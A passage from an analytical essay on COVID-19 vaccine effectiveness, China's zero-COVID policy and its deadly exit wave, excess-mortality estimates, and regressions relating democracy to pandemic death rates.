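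Hong Kong offered both CoronaVac and BioNTech's vaccine for free, so its Omicron wave in early 2022 provides the best comparison of the two. The table shows two estimates of how much each vaccine reduced the risk of death for people aged 80 and over. The first two rows come from *Effectiveness of BNT162b2 and CoronaVac vaccinations against SARS-CoV-2 omicron infection* (Wan, Mok and colleagues, 2022), and the third from *Estimation of Vaccine Effectiveness of CoronaVac and BNT162b2 Against Severe Outcomes* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023).

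| | CoronaVac | BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| Two doses (Wan and colleagues) | 75% | 93% |
| Three doses (Wan and colleagues) | 95% | 96% |
| Two doses (Wei and colleagues) | 61% | 53% |

The studies differ on which vaccine was better after two doses because they measured different things. Wei and colleagues compared infected people who died with infected people who survived. This comparison leaves out the deaths a vaccine prevents by stopping infection, which BioNTech's vaccine did better. They also included people whose last dose was more than six months old, and more of these people had received BioNTech's vaccine. Wan and colleagues excluded them and compared those who died with patients in general, so 75 percent is the better estimate of CoronaVac's total protection in the first six months. Fung and colleagues cite a third Hong Kong study that estimated it at only 55 percent.

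According to Wan and colleagues' figures, old people with two doses of CoronaVac were still nearly four times as likely to die as those with two doses of BioNTech's vaccine. After three doses, the difference almost disappeared. China's refusal of foreign vaccines therefore probably did less harm than its failure to give old people enough doses of its own. In Hong Kong, where both vaccines were available, 69 percent of the people whose deaths Wan and colleagues studied were unvaccinated.

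Brazil used the same Chinese vaccine in a different order. *Estimating the early impact of vaccination against COVID-19 on deaths* describes how it vaccinated people over 80 in January and February 2021, mostly with CoronaVac. In Serrana, a town of 27,000 where researchers vaccinated most adults with CoronaVac, deaths fell by 95 percent. But *A Review of Inactivated COVID-19 Vaccine Development in China* reports that CoronaVac cut deaths by 61 percent in Brazilians aged 70 or older during a wave of the Gamma variant. *Effectiveness of CoronaVac and BNT162b2 COVID-19 mass vaccination in Colombia* reports a 56 percent reduction in deaths in people under 80 and no clear benefit across everyone over 40.

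China's refusal to approve the BioNTech vaccine is hard to explain on medical grounds. BioNTech had a Chinese partner, Fosun, which supplied Hong Kong, and by 2022 people around the world had received the vaccine. Approving it would have meant admitting that a foreign product was better than the vaccines China was giving away as proof of its scientific success. National pride also influences democracies, but in a democracy doctors and opposition politicians could have campaigned for the better vaccine.

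### Hoarding, diplomacy and propaganda

Democracies protected their own voters first, since elections give leaders little reason to prevent deaths abroad. Rich countries bought far more than their share of the early supply, and companies failed to deliver what they had promised to COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines. Some doses reached poor countries just before they expired. According to *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022), 69 percent of people in high-income countries had received a full course by 8 December 2021, compared with under 4 percent in low-income ones. CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year* reports that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had reached the WHO's target of 40 percent.

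That left an opening for China. In May 2020 Xi promised that its vaccine would be a "global public good". In July President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines said he had pleaded with Xi for early access. In the same speech he promised to stop challenging China's claims in the South China Sea. Days later China agreed to give the Philippines priority. China's offer was self-interested but also useful, since Sinovac's vaccine became the main one available in the Philippines for about a year.

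The American military responded by secretly trying to discredit the Chinese vaccine. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes at least 300 fake Twitter accounts that posed as Filipinos and attacked Chinese masks, tests and vaccines. In Central Asia and the Middle East, other accounts told Muslims that the vaccines contained pork gelatin. At least six senior American diplomats objected, but a secret order from 2019 allowed commanders to bypass them. Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020, but the campaign continued into Joe Biden's presidency, until the White House banned it in spring 2021.

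Nobody knows how many people the Pentagon's campaign dissuaded from getting vaccinated. In June 2021, when only 2.1 million of 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, Duterte threatened to jail people who refused. But vaccines were also in short supply, and problems with a dengue vaccine had already frightened many people. China also ran a disinformation campaign, which blamed the American army for the virus. Still, the Pentagon's campaign is a serious mark against a democracy. Government officials knew that it was endangering people, and the public learned of it only when reporters exposed it three years after it ended.

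Democracies also struggled to persuade their citizens to get vaccinated. In the United States, many Republicans refused vaccines that were free and plentiful, and people died as a result.

### How many deaths vaccines prevented

Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, or 14.4 million based on official death counts. They fitted an epidemic model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, to infer how fast the virus was spreading, then reran the model without vaccines.

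John Ioannidis and colleagues published a much lower estimate in 2025. They estimated that vaccines prevented 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024, with a range from 1.4 to 4.0 million, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. About nine in ten of the people saved were 60 or older.

The higher figure includes people whom vaccines protected indirectly, by slowing the spread of the virus, but this can explain only a small part of the gap, because Watson and colleagues attributed 15.5 million of their 19.8 million averted deaths to direct protection. The rest must come mainly from different estimates of how many people would have caught the virus without vaccines, and how many of those would have died.

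On the first point, Watson and colleagues probably went too high. Their model assumed the same underlying pattern of transmission with or without vaccines, but as deaths rose, people would surely have taken more precautions and governments would have imposed more restrictions. On the second, Ioannidis may have gone too low. His projection of 153,000 to 249,000 deaths in China's reopening wave was also far below those of other models, most of which exceeded a million. The number of deaths prevented may well lie between the two estimates, and even the lower one is a very large benefit.

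### Regime type, wealth and scientific base

More democratic countries tended to vaccinate a larger share of their people. *Correlation of geopolitics, education, democracy with COVID-19 vaccination rate* reports a correlation of 0.48 across 165 countries between the Democracy Index and the share of people who had received two doses. This figure doesn't account for wealth, and richer countries tend to be more democratic and could buy vaccines earlier.

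*How education and GDP drive the COVID-19 vaccination campaign* adjusts for income, schooling and new cases. Full democracies reached 1 percent coverage about 22 days before authoritarian states, although the estimate is imprecise. Four more years of average schooling were associated with a lead of the same size. By 20 percent coverage, the difference between full democracies and authoritarian states was no longer statistically significant. Hybrid regimes reached 10 percent even sooner than full democracies, which is hard to explain if democracy itself made rollouts faster. Countries with more effective administrations also vaccinated more people.

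The effect of regime type on vaccine invention is harder to test, because only a handful of countries produced a major vaccine in the first year. The most effective vaccines came mostly from rich democracies with strong universities and drug companies, but most democracies developed none. China and Russia both developed useful vaccines quickly. Wealth and scientific base probably explain most of the difference between countries that developed vaccines and those that didn't, though academic freedom may have helped build that base over decades.

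Regime type made a clearer difference when political leaders wanted something the medical evidence did not support. Putin got his vaccine approved before the trial, while Trump had to wait for the FDA. Xi's government could withhold a better vaccine from the public throughout the pandemic without having to defend the decision in court or at an election.

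## China's zero-COVID policy and its sudden end

From April 2020, when Wuhan's lockdown ended, until December 2022, the Chinese government tried to stop every outbreak by testing, quarantine and local lockdown, a policy known as zero-COVID. For almost three years, mainland China had one of the lowest death tolls in the world. China had not vaccinated enough of its oldest people, but this did little harm while hardly anyone was catching the virus. After the government dropped the policy, most of the population caught the virus within about two months, and probably more than a million people died.

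### How the policy worked

For most of this period, few people in China were under lockdown. Deborah Seligsohn, a political scientist quoted in ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID*, points out that most residents did not have to take regular tests until 2022. A phone app called the health code stayed green as long as they kept away from areas with cases. Travellers from abroad went into quarantine. When an infection got past quarantine, officials tried to find everyone who might have caught it before they could infect others.

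Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the mechanism of citywide test-trace-isolate Zero-COVID policy and exit strategy*, describe how citywide testing, tracing and isolation worked. The city tested all its residents, usually over two or three days. Laboratories saved time by mixing samples from five or ten people, except in high-risk districts, where they tested later samples one by one. A positive result turned a person's code red in the health code app, which used location data to warn contacts. Officials isolated those contacts and their own contacts, then repeated the citywide testing until they found no new infections. In the team's model, ending a 2021 outbreak of the Delta variant in Fujian province took about 30 days and ten rounds of testing.

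The model also shows why the policy depended on catching outbreaks early. Suppose officials trace *c* contacts for each infected person, and each of those contacts has *c* − 1 others:

- People isolated per case = c + c(c − 1) = c²

If each person has ten contacts, isolating the contacts of a case and their contacts puts about 100 people into isolation. A city with 50 new cases a day would have to isolate about 5,000 people a day, which is difficult but possible. With 5,000 new cases a day, it would have to isolate about half a million people a day.

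An outbreak shrinks only when each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. If each infects *R* others before a city tightens its rules, the new measures must cut transmission by more than 1 − 1/*R*. *Threshold conditions for curbing COVID-19 with a dynamic zero-case policy* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimated that *R* was as high as 3.3 early in Shanghai's 2022 outbreak, which would require a cut of about 70 percent. The paper counted 101 outbreaks in mainland China by the end of May 2022, all of which the authorities ended.

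| Variant | Outbreaks | Average peak (new cases a day) | Average length (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and Alpha | 39 | 44 | 31 |
| Delta | 19 | 48 | 23 |
| Omicron | 43 | 74 | 45 |

The table understates how much harder Omicron was to control. The average peaks leave out the five largest outbreaks, four of which were Omicron. The 43 Omicron outbreaks also came in less than five months, while the other 58 were spread over two years.

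### Hong Kong and Shanghai

Hong Kong, a Chinese territory with its own health system, had also kept the virus out. It recorded only 211 local COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021. When Omicron began to spread there in January 2022, just 18 percent of people aged 80 and over had received two vaccine doses (Smith, Hakim and colleagues, *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage*, 2022). By 21 March, 5,906 people had died. Nearly all were 60 or older, and 70 percent of those were unvaccinated.

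Hong Kong's daily deaths peaked at 38 per million people, one of the highest rates anywhere during the pandemic. New Zealand had a similar surge in infections, but its daily deaths peaked at 2.1 per million because 95 percent of its people aged 60 and over had received two vaccine doses. Smith and colleagues suggest that the success of zero-COVID may have made old people in Hong Kong complacent about vaccination. China CDC helped with this analysis, published in April 2022, so Beijing had eight months' warning before zero-COVID ended of what Omicron could do to an unprotected elderly population.

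Hong Kong, at least, counted its COVID-19 deaths accurately. *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths* (Xin, Law and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the city had about 13,500 excess deaths in 2022, only a tenth more than the 12,228 deaths among people who had tested positive.

On the mainland, Shanghai did not at first use the citywide testing and closures that Tianjin had used against Omicron. *Response to global public health emergency* reports that Shanghai had 53 times as many cases as Tianjin, with less than twice the population. Shanghai reported 27,605 new cases on 13 April. A lockdown of about two months ended the outbreak. This showed that China could still suppress Omicron, but only by confining the residents of its richest city for most of the spring.

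### Why China did not prepare

*The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (Pei, 2023) traces the lack of preparation to what Xi told the party in 2022. On 17 March, he said that "perseverance is victory" and threatened to punish officials who lost control of the virus. On 5 May, during Shanghai's lockdown, he told the party to fight anyone who distorted or questioned the policy. In a paper published the same month, Cai and colleagues used a model to estimate that an uncontrolled Omicron wave could kill 1.55 million people in six months, and recommended how China could reopen in stages.

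Xi was due to receive a third term as party leader at a congress in October, and the leadership wanted no loss of control before then. Pei argues that local officials would have looked disloyal if they had stocked up on fever medicine, added hospital beds or pushed harder to vaccinate old people. Pei infers this from speeches, and the argument is more convincing for beds and medicine than for vaccines, since the government had been promoting vaccination for more than a year. Hong Kong had also failed to vaccinate most of its oldest residents, so complacency was probably as important as fear in leaving old people on the mainland unvaccinated.

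Meanwhile, the policy was becoming much more expensive. China's economy grew 4.8 percent year on year in the first quarter of 2022, but barely grew in the second, when lockdowns spread. Health spending rose by nearly 18 percent over the year, about 12 percentage points more than the rise in other spending. Pei attributes that difference, 229 billion yuan ($33 billion), to zero-COVID. Bank of China analysts estimated that another year of mass testing and quarantine centres would cost about 700 billion yuan (more than $100 billion).

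Local governments paid most of the bill while a property slump was reducing their income from land sales. These figures exclude wages and sales lost in lockdowns, which were probably a much larger cost.

### November's easing and the protests

Reported infections fell during the party congress of 16 to 22 October and doubled in the week after 28 October. Either local officials had suppressed the virus especially hard for the congress or someone had adjusted the numbers. On 10 November the leadership approved twenty measures that shortened quarantine and limited mass testing. Few people expected the policy itself to end soon. A commentary in The Japan Times (2022) argued that economists kept predicting its end too early because they overlooked how closely Xi had tied himself to it.

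Seligsohn says most cities did not try to relax their rules, and those that did found too many cases and tightened them again. Then a deadly apartment fire in Urumqi, in the far west, made people more afraid of being locked in their homes. From 26 November, crowds in many cities protested against the lockdowns, some holding blank sheets of paper. According to Thornton, a specialist in Chinese politics, the movement brought together workers who had lost income, students and middle-class residents tired of restrictions, and Chinese people abroad who spread the news online.

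On 30 November the vice premier in charge of the pandemic response spoke of a "new situation", without mentioning zero-COVID. On 7 December the government let people with mild infections isolate at home and ended most compulsory testing. A month later it reopened the border.

The Spectator Australia reports that, according to the state news agency Xinhua, the leadership decided on 10 November, before the protests, to ease controls. But that decision explains only the first, cautious step. On 22 November the government was still promising not to change zero-COVID. On 27 November a front-page commentary in the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, pledged to maintain the policy, but another commentary under the same pen name the next day did not mention it. Pei infers that the leadership held an emergency meeting on 27 November and decided to end the policy quickly.

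Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a party newspaper, told the South China Morning Post that the protests were a major factor in speeding up the exit (*How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*). Zhuoran Li, in an article summarised by ChinaSource, argues instead that local officials read Beijing's vague instructions as permission to drop all controls, and that Beijing then had to accept the result. Both could be true, since Beijing may have wanted a quick exit without expecting every city to open at once.

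The protests probably influenced the timing of China's exit from zero-COVID more than the decision to exit. Pei and Thornton, writing in China Leadership Monitor, regard the protests as a secondary cause. The virus was spreading intensively before the controls ended, according to the WHO, and the government was running out of ways to stop it.

### A wave without brakes

China's first nationwide wave came in winter, with no plan to slow it down. China CDC's regular testing of a sample of 420,000 people in 22 provinces suggests that about 90 percent of the population caught the virus between 16 December and 19 January. Pharmacies ran out of fever medicine, and hospitals and crematoriums could not cope. The government restricted access to Pfizer's antiviral drug Paxlovid by leaving it out of the national insurance scheme.

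The speed of the wave was itself dangerous. In Hong Kong, infected people were about three times as likely to die in the worst weeks as earlier or later, probably because hospitals were full. *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined China CDC's test results with vaccination records and death rates by age, and estimated 1.41 million COVID-19 deaths. The estimate rises to 2.11 million if overcrowding raised death rates at the peak as much as it had in Hong Kong.

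On 16 February 2023 the leadership called China's exit from the pandemic a miracle in the history of human civilisation.

### Counting the reopening deaths

China CDC reported about 81,000 COVID-19 deaths from 9 December to 30 January, all of them in hospitals. Only about a quarter of all deaths in China happen in hospitals. If the same was true of COVID-19 deaths, the total would have been over 300,000, even by the government's narrow criteria for attributing a death to the virus. The government changed those criteria twice in December.

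The systematic review by Fung and colleagues, published in February 2026, found seven studies that estimated excess deaths from all causes. Four of them give a figure for the country or its cities, ranging from 0.71 million to 1.87 million. None of these four teams had access to national death records, so they looked for substitutes:

- Huang, Li and Yin (2023), in *Inferring China’s excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used searches on Baidu, China's main search engine, for six terms such as "cremation" and "obituary". They assumed that deaths rose in the same proportion as searches, as they roughly had before the pandemic.
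- Raphson and Lipsitch used obituaries from academic institutions.
- Jha, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Excess deaths in China during SARS-CoV-2 viral waves in 2022–2023*, surveyed 8,004 adults about deaths in their families. They found 50 deaths among people aged 60 and over in December and January, where they would have expected about 24. They applied that doubling to the whole country.
- Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, used death notices for staff at three universities in Beijing and Harbin. They then used Baidu searches to extend the result to other provinces.

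| Study | Population and period | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | everyone, December to February | 0.71 million |
| Raphson and Lipsitch | city residents, December and January | 0.92 million (0.43 to 1.45) |
| Jha and colleagues | aged 60 and over, December and January | 1.35 million |
| Xiao and colleagues | aged 30 and over, December and January | 1.87 million (0.71 to 4.43) |

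Fung and colleagues judged that five of the seven studies, including all four in the table, had a high risk of bias. The other two used official death registers from parts of Shanghai and received full marks. One town's register showed 317 deaths in two months, 154 percent more than the 125 expected. A larger district's showed 20,990 deaths in eleven weeks, 174 percent more than the 7,651 expected.

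### Why the estimates differ so much

Fung and colleagues attribute the gap between the lowest and highest estimates to the number of deaths each team expected without the wave, but the expected deaths they compare cover different periods and age groups. Huang and colleagues' estimate implies 2.9 million deaths, from which Fung and colleagues subtract the 2.2 million expected over three months in the whole population. Xiao and colleagues estimated 3.17 million deaths and subtracted the 1.30 million expected over two months among people aged 30 and over. Huang and colleagues also published monthly figures, so the same two months can be compared.

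| | Huang and colleagues, three months | Huang and colleagues, two months | Xiao and colleagues, two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 2.20 million | 1.51 million | 1.30 million |
| Total deaths | 2.91 million | 2.20 million | 3.17 million |
| Excess deaths | 0.71 million | 0.69 million | 1.87 million |
| Increase | 32% | 45% | 144% |

Over the same two months, the two teams' expected deaths differ by only about 0.2 million, partly because one count leaves out people under 30, while their totals differ by almost a million. Both teams calculated excess deaths by multiplying expected deaths by an estimated percentage increase, so a lower baseline would have reduced their results. With Huang and colleagues' baseline, Xiao and colleagues would have estimated about 2.2 million excess deaths. The teams therefore disagree mainly about whether deaths rose by about half or more than doubled.

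The registers from Shanghai support the larger increase. Xiao and colleagues estimated that deaths in Shanghai rose by 176 percent, very close to the district's 174 percent, although their margin of error runs from 68 to 415 percent. The registers may overstate the rise a little, because their baselines came mostly from the zero-COVID years, when fewer people than usual may have died. Huang and colleagues' index implies about 190,000 excess deaths in October and November 2022, just before the exit, when reported infections were far too few to cause so many. The index may have been reflecting something other than deaths.

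The national death totals suggest a figure in the middle. According to Jha and colleagues, China's National Bureau of Statistics reported 10.4 million deaths in 2022 and 11.1 million in 2023, compared with an average of 10.0 million a year from 2018 to 2020. That is 1.5 million extra deaths over two years, though population ageing would have caused some of them anyway. The totals could be too low, but they fit an exit wave of roughly 1 to 1.5 million deaths better than one of 1.9 million. The estimates by Jha's and Du's teams also fall within that range, though Du's counts only deaths from COVID-19.

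### The yearbooks that show no excess

Yao Li's 2025 study used official population yearbooks and found no excess deaths. Adjusted for age and sex, deaths from November 2022 to October 2023 were 9 percent below the number expected from 2015 to 2019 death rates. If that were right, the exit wave would have been too small to show up in a full year of data.

The yearbook data are too unreliable to support that conclusion. They come from surveys that usually cover one person in a thousand. For the year to October 2021, they imply only 5.3 million deaths after adjustment, about half the official annual total. Changes in the population's age structure could not explain that gap. The yearbooks also suggest that infant deaths had fallen by more than 70 percent since the late 2010s, which is hard to believe. The surveys evidently missed many deaths, probably more in some years than in others.

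When Yao Li compared 2023 with 2021 instead, the same data showed almost two million excess deaths. That figure is no more trustworthy, because the surveys seem to have missed the most deaths in 2021. Neither comparison is a good reason to reject the estimates from other sources.

### China's toll compared with other countries

The range of 0.71 to 1.87 million excess deaths equals about 50 to 133 per 100,000 people in a population of 1.41 billion. The table compares this rate with Xin and colleagues' figure for Hong Kong and the estimates for 2020 to 2022 by Chen, Ye and colleagues.

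| | Excess deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2020–2022 | −21 |
| China, exit wave | 50 to 133 |
| Australia, 2020–2022 | 81 |
| Hong Kong, 2022 | 184 |
| England and Wales, 2020–2022 | 268 |
| United States, 2020–2022 | 405 |

China's figure covers only the exit wave, but adding the earlier years would change it little. The IHME estimated 17,900 excess deaths in China for 2020 and 2021, or about one per 100,000 people. The top of Xiao and colleagues' margin of error, 4.43 million deaths, would put China's rate at 314 per 100,000, still well below America's. At the American rate, 5.7 million people would have died in China.

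China's record looks even better in Huang and colleagues' estimates. They estimate that China had 1.48 million fewer deaths than normal from January 2020 to November 2022, perhaps because restrictions also reduced other infections and accidents. Including deaths from the exit wave, China had about 768,000 fewer deaths than normal over the whole period. With Jha and colleagues' higher estimate for the exit wave, China would have had only slightly fewer deaths than normal.

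The estimate of 1.48 million fewer deaths is much less certain than it looks. It is less than 6 percent of the deaths expected in those 35 months, so a small shift from Baidu to other search engines or apps could have produced it. The death registers for early 2020 showed a similar fall outside Hubei, but that could have been chance. Zero-COVID probably prevented some deaths from other causes, though nobody knows how many.

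### A success that went on too long

The case for zero-COVID is that it kept the virus away from most people until they had been vaccinated and a less deadly variant had replaced the earlier ones. The comparison with America and Britain supports this. A badly managed exit does not cancel this benefit, because under a weaker policy the people who died in December 2022 might have died in 2020 or 2021, along with many others.

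Three democracies, New Zealand, Taiwan and South Korea, gained the same benefit by postponing most infections until 2022. They had far fewer people to protect and borders that were easier to control, but they also had lower death rates. Each reported about 50 to 57 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people that year, while Jha and colleagues estimate 96 excess deaths per 100,000 for China. Reported and excess deaths are different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a better exit could have saved several hundred thousand lives.

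The delay also meant that workers in China lost income in repeated lockdowns and some patients probably went without treatment. Hong Kong had about 1,800 excess deaths from diseases other than COVID-19 in 2020, roughly ten times its COVID-19 deaths that year, possibly because people put off going to hospital. By 2022 the main benefit of these sacrifices was time to prepare for reopening, and the government made little use of that time.

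Pei concludes that China's system was too centralised to correct its course, although dropping the policy so quickly also showed some pragmatism. New Zealand's government was also slow to plan for the end of its elimination policy, so autocracy cannot be the whole explanation for China's delay. But New Zealanders could call for a change of policy without being accused of disloyalty. In China, Xi had treated criticism of the policy as an attack on the party, and the leadership changed course only after street protests.

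China's disease surveillance system records deaths in areas that are home to about a fifth of the population. Jha and colleagues point out that publishing these records by date, age and place would allow researchers to directly measure the excess deaths that followed the end of zero-COVID. When Fung and colleagues published their review more than three years after the wave, they still had to rely on data from search engines, obituaries and two parts of Shanghai.

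## Regime type and deaths across all countries

China's reopening wave and New Zealand's slow exit from elimination are single cases, and other cases seem to support the opposite conclusion. Regressions that include every country with usable data leave less room for picking examples, but their results depend heavily on which deaths they count. Autocracies appear to have done better than democracies when studies use official COVID-19 deaths. Most studies of excess mortality find no such advantage, and some find that democracies did better.

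### What a cross-country regression does

A cross-country regression treats each country as one observation and finds the straight line that best links democracy scores to death rates. Researchers add other variables so that they compare countries which are alike in other respects:

- Deaths per head = a + b × democracy + c × median age + d × income + … + error

The error is whatever the variables don't explain, and the regression uses the values of a, b, c and d that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The number of interest, b, is the difference in deaths associated with one more point of democracy among countries with the same population age, income and so on.

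The other variables control for confounders such as age. Autocracies tend to have younger populations, so if a researcher leaves out median age, b includes its effect and democracies look worse than they were. Regressions can't adjust for unmeasured differences, so a regression alone is rarely enough to prove that democracy caused a difference in deaths.

### The early advantage in official deaths

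Studies from the first months of the pandemic used official deaths because little other data was available. In *Political regime and COVID 19 death rate*, Cassan and Van Steenvoort (2021) compared 137 countries 50 days after each had reached 0.4 confirmed cases per 100,000 people. The average reported death rate was 7.3 times as high in democracies as in autocracies, roughly 4.5 deaths per 100,000 against 0.6.

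Cassan and Van Steenvoort set out three possible explanations for why autocracies reported fewer deaths. Autocracies may have been more efficient at keeping people apart, as Cepaluni and colleagues had argued in 2020. They may have hidden deaths. Or they may have differed in other ways, such as having younger populations and doing fewer tests. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers adjusted first for fixed characteristics such as age, income, hospital beds, air pollution and region, and then also for the strictness of each government's rules. If better policy explained the gap in deaths, the gap should have remained after the first adjustment and shrunk after the second. If autocracies were hiding deaths, it should have remained after both.

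The gap disappeared after the first adjustment. Two groups of variables mattered most, one covering old age and pollution and the other geography. Geography is hardly an explanation, since it stands for any regional differences that the other variables miss.

The published version of the paper, *Political regime and COVID 19 death rate* (2021), followed countries for a full year and reached a different conclusion. The early gap still vanished after adjustment, but a large gap remained a year into the pandemic. The paper attributes this later gap to manipulation by autocracies, which it estimates may have hidden about 400,000 deaths. It infers manipulation by ruling out other explanations, but any unmeasured difference that began to matter later in 2020 would have produced the same gap. The estimate is also small compared with the undercount of more than seven million that Karlinsky and Shayo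 found for 2020 and 2021.

### Colonial history as an instrument

*Curse of Democracy*, by the economists Narita and Sudo (2021), is the most ambitious attempt to show that democracy itself caused deaths. In its initial, simple comparison, a rise of one standard deviation in Freedom House's democracy index, about the difference between Indonesia and France, was associated with 264 more reported COVID-19 deaths per million people in 2020. The average country reported 285 per million.

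To get from this correlation to a cause, they used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that shifts democracy but has no other connection with deaths, a little like a lottery that hands out regimes. It has to meet two conditions:

- Relevance: the instrument really does predict how democratic a country is today.
- Exclusion: the instrument affects COVID-19 deaths only through democracy.

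Researchers can check relevance in the data. They have to argue for exclusion.

Narita and Sudo borrowed five sets of instruments from research on economic growth. The best known is the death rate of European soldiers, bishops and sailors in the colonies. Europeans settled and built institutions that protected individual rights where few of them died of disease, but set up governments to extract resources where many died, and these differences have lasted. The other instruments are population density in the 1500s, the origin of the country's legal system, the share of people who speak English or another western European language (along with a measure of how well placed the country is for trade), and the crops and minerals the country produces.

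The calculation first predicts each country's democracy score from the instrument, then relates deaths to the predicted score instead of the actual one. A later version of the study, Narita (2025), in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, reports that democracy today is 0.8 standard deviations lower when settler mortality is about 2.7 times as high. The final estimate for this instrument is 21 more excess deaths per 100,000 people for each standard deviation of democracy. This implies that the countries with higher settler mortality also had about 17 fewer excess deaths per 100,000. The method divides 17 by 0.8 and attributes the whole result to democracy.

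The five strategies in the 2021 paper produced estimates of 297 to 441 additional reported deaths per million for each standard deviation increase in democracy. The suggested reason was that democracies began with weaker and narrower restrictions, although they were no slower to introduce some kind of measure.

The exclusion condition, that settler mortality is linked to reported COVID-19 deaths only through democracy, is very hard to believe here. The diseases that killed settlers were worst in the tropics, where populations today are younger and governments register fewer deaths. Both factors lower reported COVID-19 deaths whether or not a country is democratic. The researchers adjusted for median age and climate, which addresses part of the problem, but not for the quality of death records.

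Narita concedes that none of the instruments is ideal, but argues that for economic growth they are probably wrong in different directions, so their agreement is reassuring. For COVID-19 deaths, low settler mortality, a sparse early population and European languages could easily all be wrong in the same direction, because all three tend to separate the Americas and Australia from much of Africa and Asia. The standard statistical test for invalid instruments cannot detect a shared error, because it only checks whether the instruments disagree.

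*Blessing or Curse of Democracy?* (Badman, Wu and colleagues, 2021) responded to the use of official deaths by comparing them with excess deaths in about 80 countries. It found that undercounting was much worse in countries with low democracy scores. Excess deaths per head were slightly lower in countries with higher EIU scores, but this result was barely statistically significant, and there was no relationship with the Polity index. The excess death counts also ended on different dates for different countries, mostly between December 2020 and April 2021, which is another reason not to read much into the weak link.

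Narita and Sudo later widened their paper to cover economic growth since 2001. The new version, *Curse of Democracy* (2021), still concluded that democracy had caused more deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. By 2025 Narita was also reporting that each standard-deviation increase in democracy had led to 22.4 more excess deaths per 100,000 people from 2020 to 2022, a quarter of the average country's figure.

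This is the most important result in favour of autocracies, since a government cannot produce it merely by hiding COVID-19 deaths. It has two serious weaknesses apart from the instruments. First, many of the death figures are predictions from a model. Second, Narita weights countries by the size of their economies, which is reasonable for studying growth but odd for studying deaths. America has a quarter of the sample's total output. China, the next largest economy, is three standard deviations less democratic and had far fewer deaths per head, so these two countries push the estimate strongly towards more deaths in democracies.

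Narita tested how much they matter for economic growth in 2020 to 2022. Without them, the estimates based on settler mortality and early population density barely changed. The estimate based on legal origin went from a loss of 0.8 percentage points to a gain of 9.3, with a standard error of 53, which is too large for the estimate to be informative.

### One model, three outcomes

Neumayer and Plümper used monthly data from March 2020 to December 2021 to run the same regression on three outcomes: official COVID-19 deaths, excess mortality and the reporting gap between the two. Each regression adjusts for recorded infections, median age, vaccination, income, government effectiveness and the strictness of restrictions in the previous month. It also allows for seasonal changes that affect a whole hemisphere, such as the near disappearance of influenza.

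The table shows the coefficients for the liberal democracy index, in deaths per 100,000 people a month, with standard errors in brackets. A coefficient gives the difference between a country that scores 1 and an otherwise similar one that scores 0.

| | 93 countries with recorded deaths | 158 countries, including predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Official COVID-19 deaths | +4.47 (2.44) | +3.61 (1.41) |
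| Excess mortality | −10.66 (5.47) | −5.26 (3.43) |
| Reporting gap | −15.13 (4.70) | −8.87 (2.90) |

The coefficient for the reporting gap is the one for excess mortality minus the one for official deaths:

- −10.66 − 4.47 = −15.13
- −5.26 − 3.61 = −8.87

The coefficient for the gap must equal the difference between the other two coefficients, because all three regressions use the same countries and explanatory variables. The three rows therefore contain only two findings, and the result for the gap is not additional evidence for them.

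The gap is nevertheless the most reliable of the three estimates. A severe wave raises both official and excess deaths, so much of the random variation cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The gap's coefficient is more than three times its standard error in both samples.

The estimate for excess mortality is much less certain. The range within about two standard errors of the estimate runs from 21 fewer deaths per 100,000 a month in the most democratic countries to no difference, so the effect is marginally significant. In the larger sample, the coefficient halves, and the range runs from 12 fewer deaths to more than one additional death. Neumayer and Plümper's conclusion that liberal democracies had lower excess mortality is therefore too strong, although their data show no sign of an autocratic advantage either.

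No country scores exactly 0 or 1. Across the actual range of scores, the most autocratic countries left 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people unreported each month than the most democratic. Scaling the other two coefficients in the same way gives about 9 more excess deaths and 4 fewer official deaths in the most autocratic countries. Underreporting on this scale would be enough to make a country with more deaths appear to have fewer.

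Neumayer and Plümper removed countries one at a time to see which ones most affected the coefficient for the gap. Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Serbia were among the most influential. All five are former communist states, so the finding may apply better to that part of the world than to autocracies in Africa or the Gulf.

### Excess deaths in other samples

Other regressions also link democracy to fewer recorded excess deaths. Across 78 countries from January 2020 to September 2021, each extra point on the liberal democracy index went with 2.18 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people. This makes sense only if the index runs from 0 to 100, because on a scale from 0 to 1 the difference between the most and least democratic countries would be negligible. On the 100-point scale, the estimated gap between them was about 180 deaths per 100,000 over 21 months. Neumayer and Plümper's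 coefficient implies nearly 200 over 22 months. The agreement is encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation because the two analyses share many countries and most of the deaths.

Across 80 countries in 2020, before vaccines were widely available, each extra point on the EIU's ten-point index went with 222 fewer excess deaths per million. That estimate adjusts for age, income, public health spending, obesity, temperature and how closely a country is tied to the rest of the world. Separate regressions on the index's five ratings show that they were not equally important:

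| One more point for | Excess deaths per million |
|---|---|
| Elections and pluralism | −76 |
| Civil liberties | −149 |
| Functioning of government | −203 |
| Political culture | −327 |
| Political participation | no significant link |

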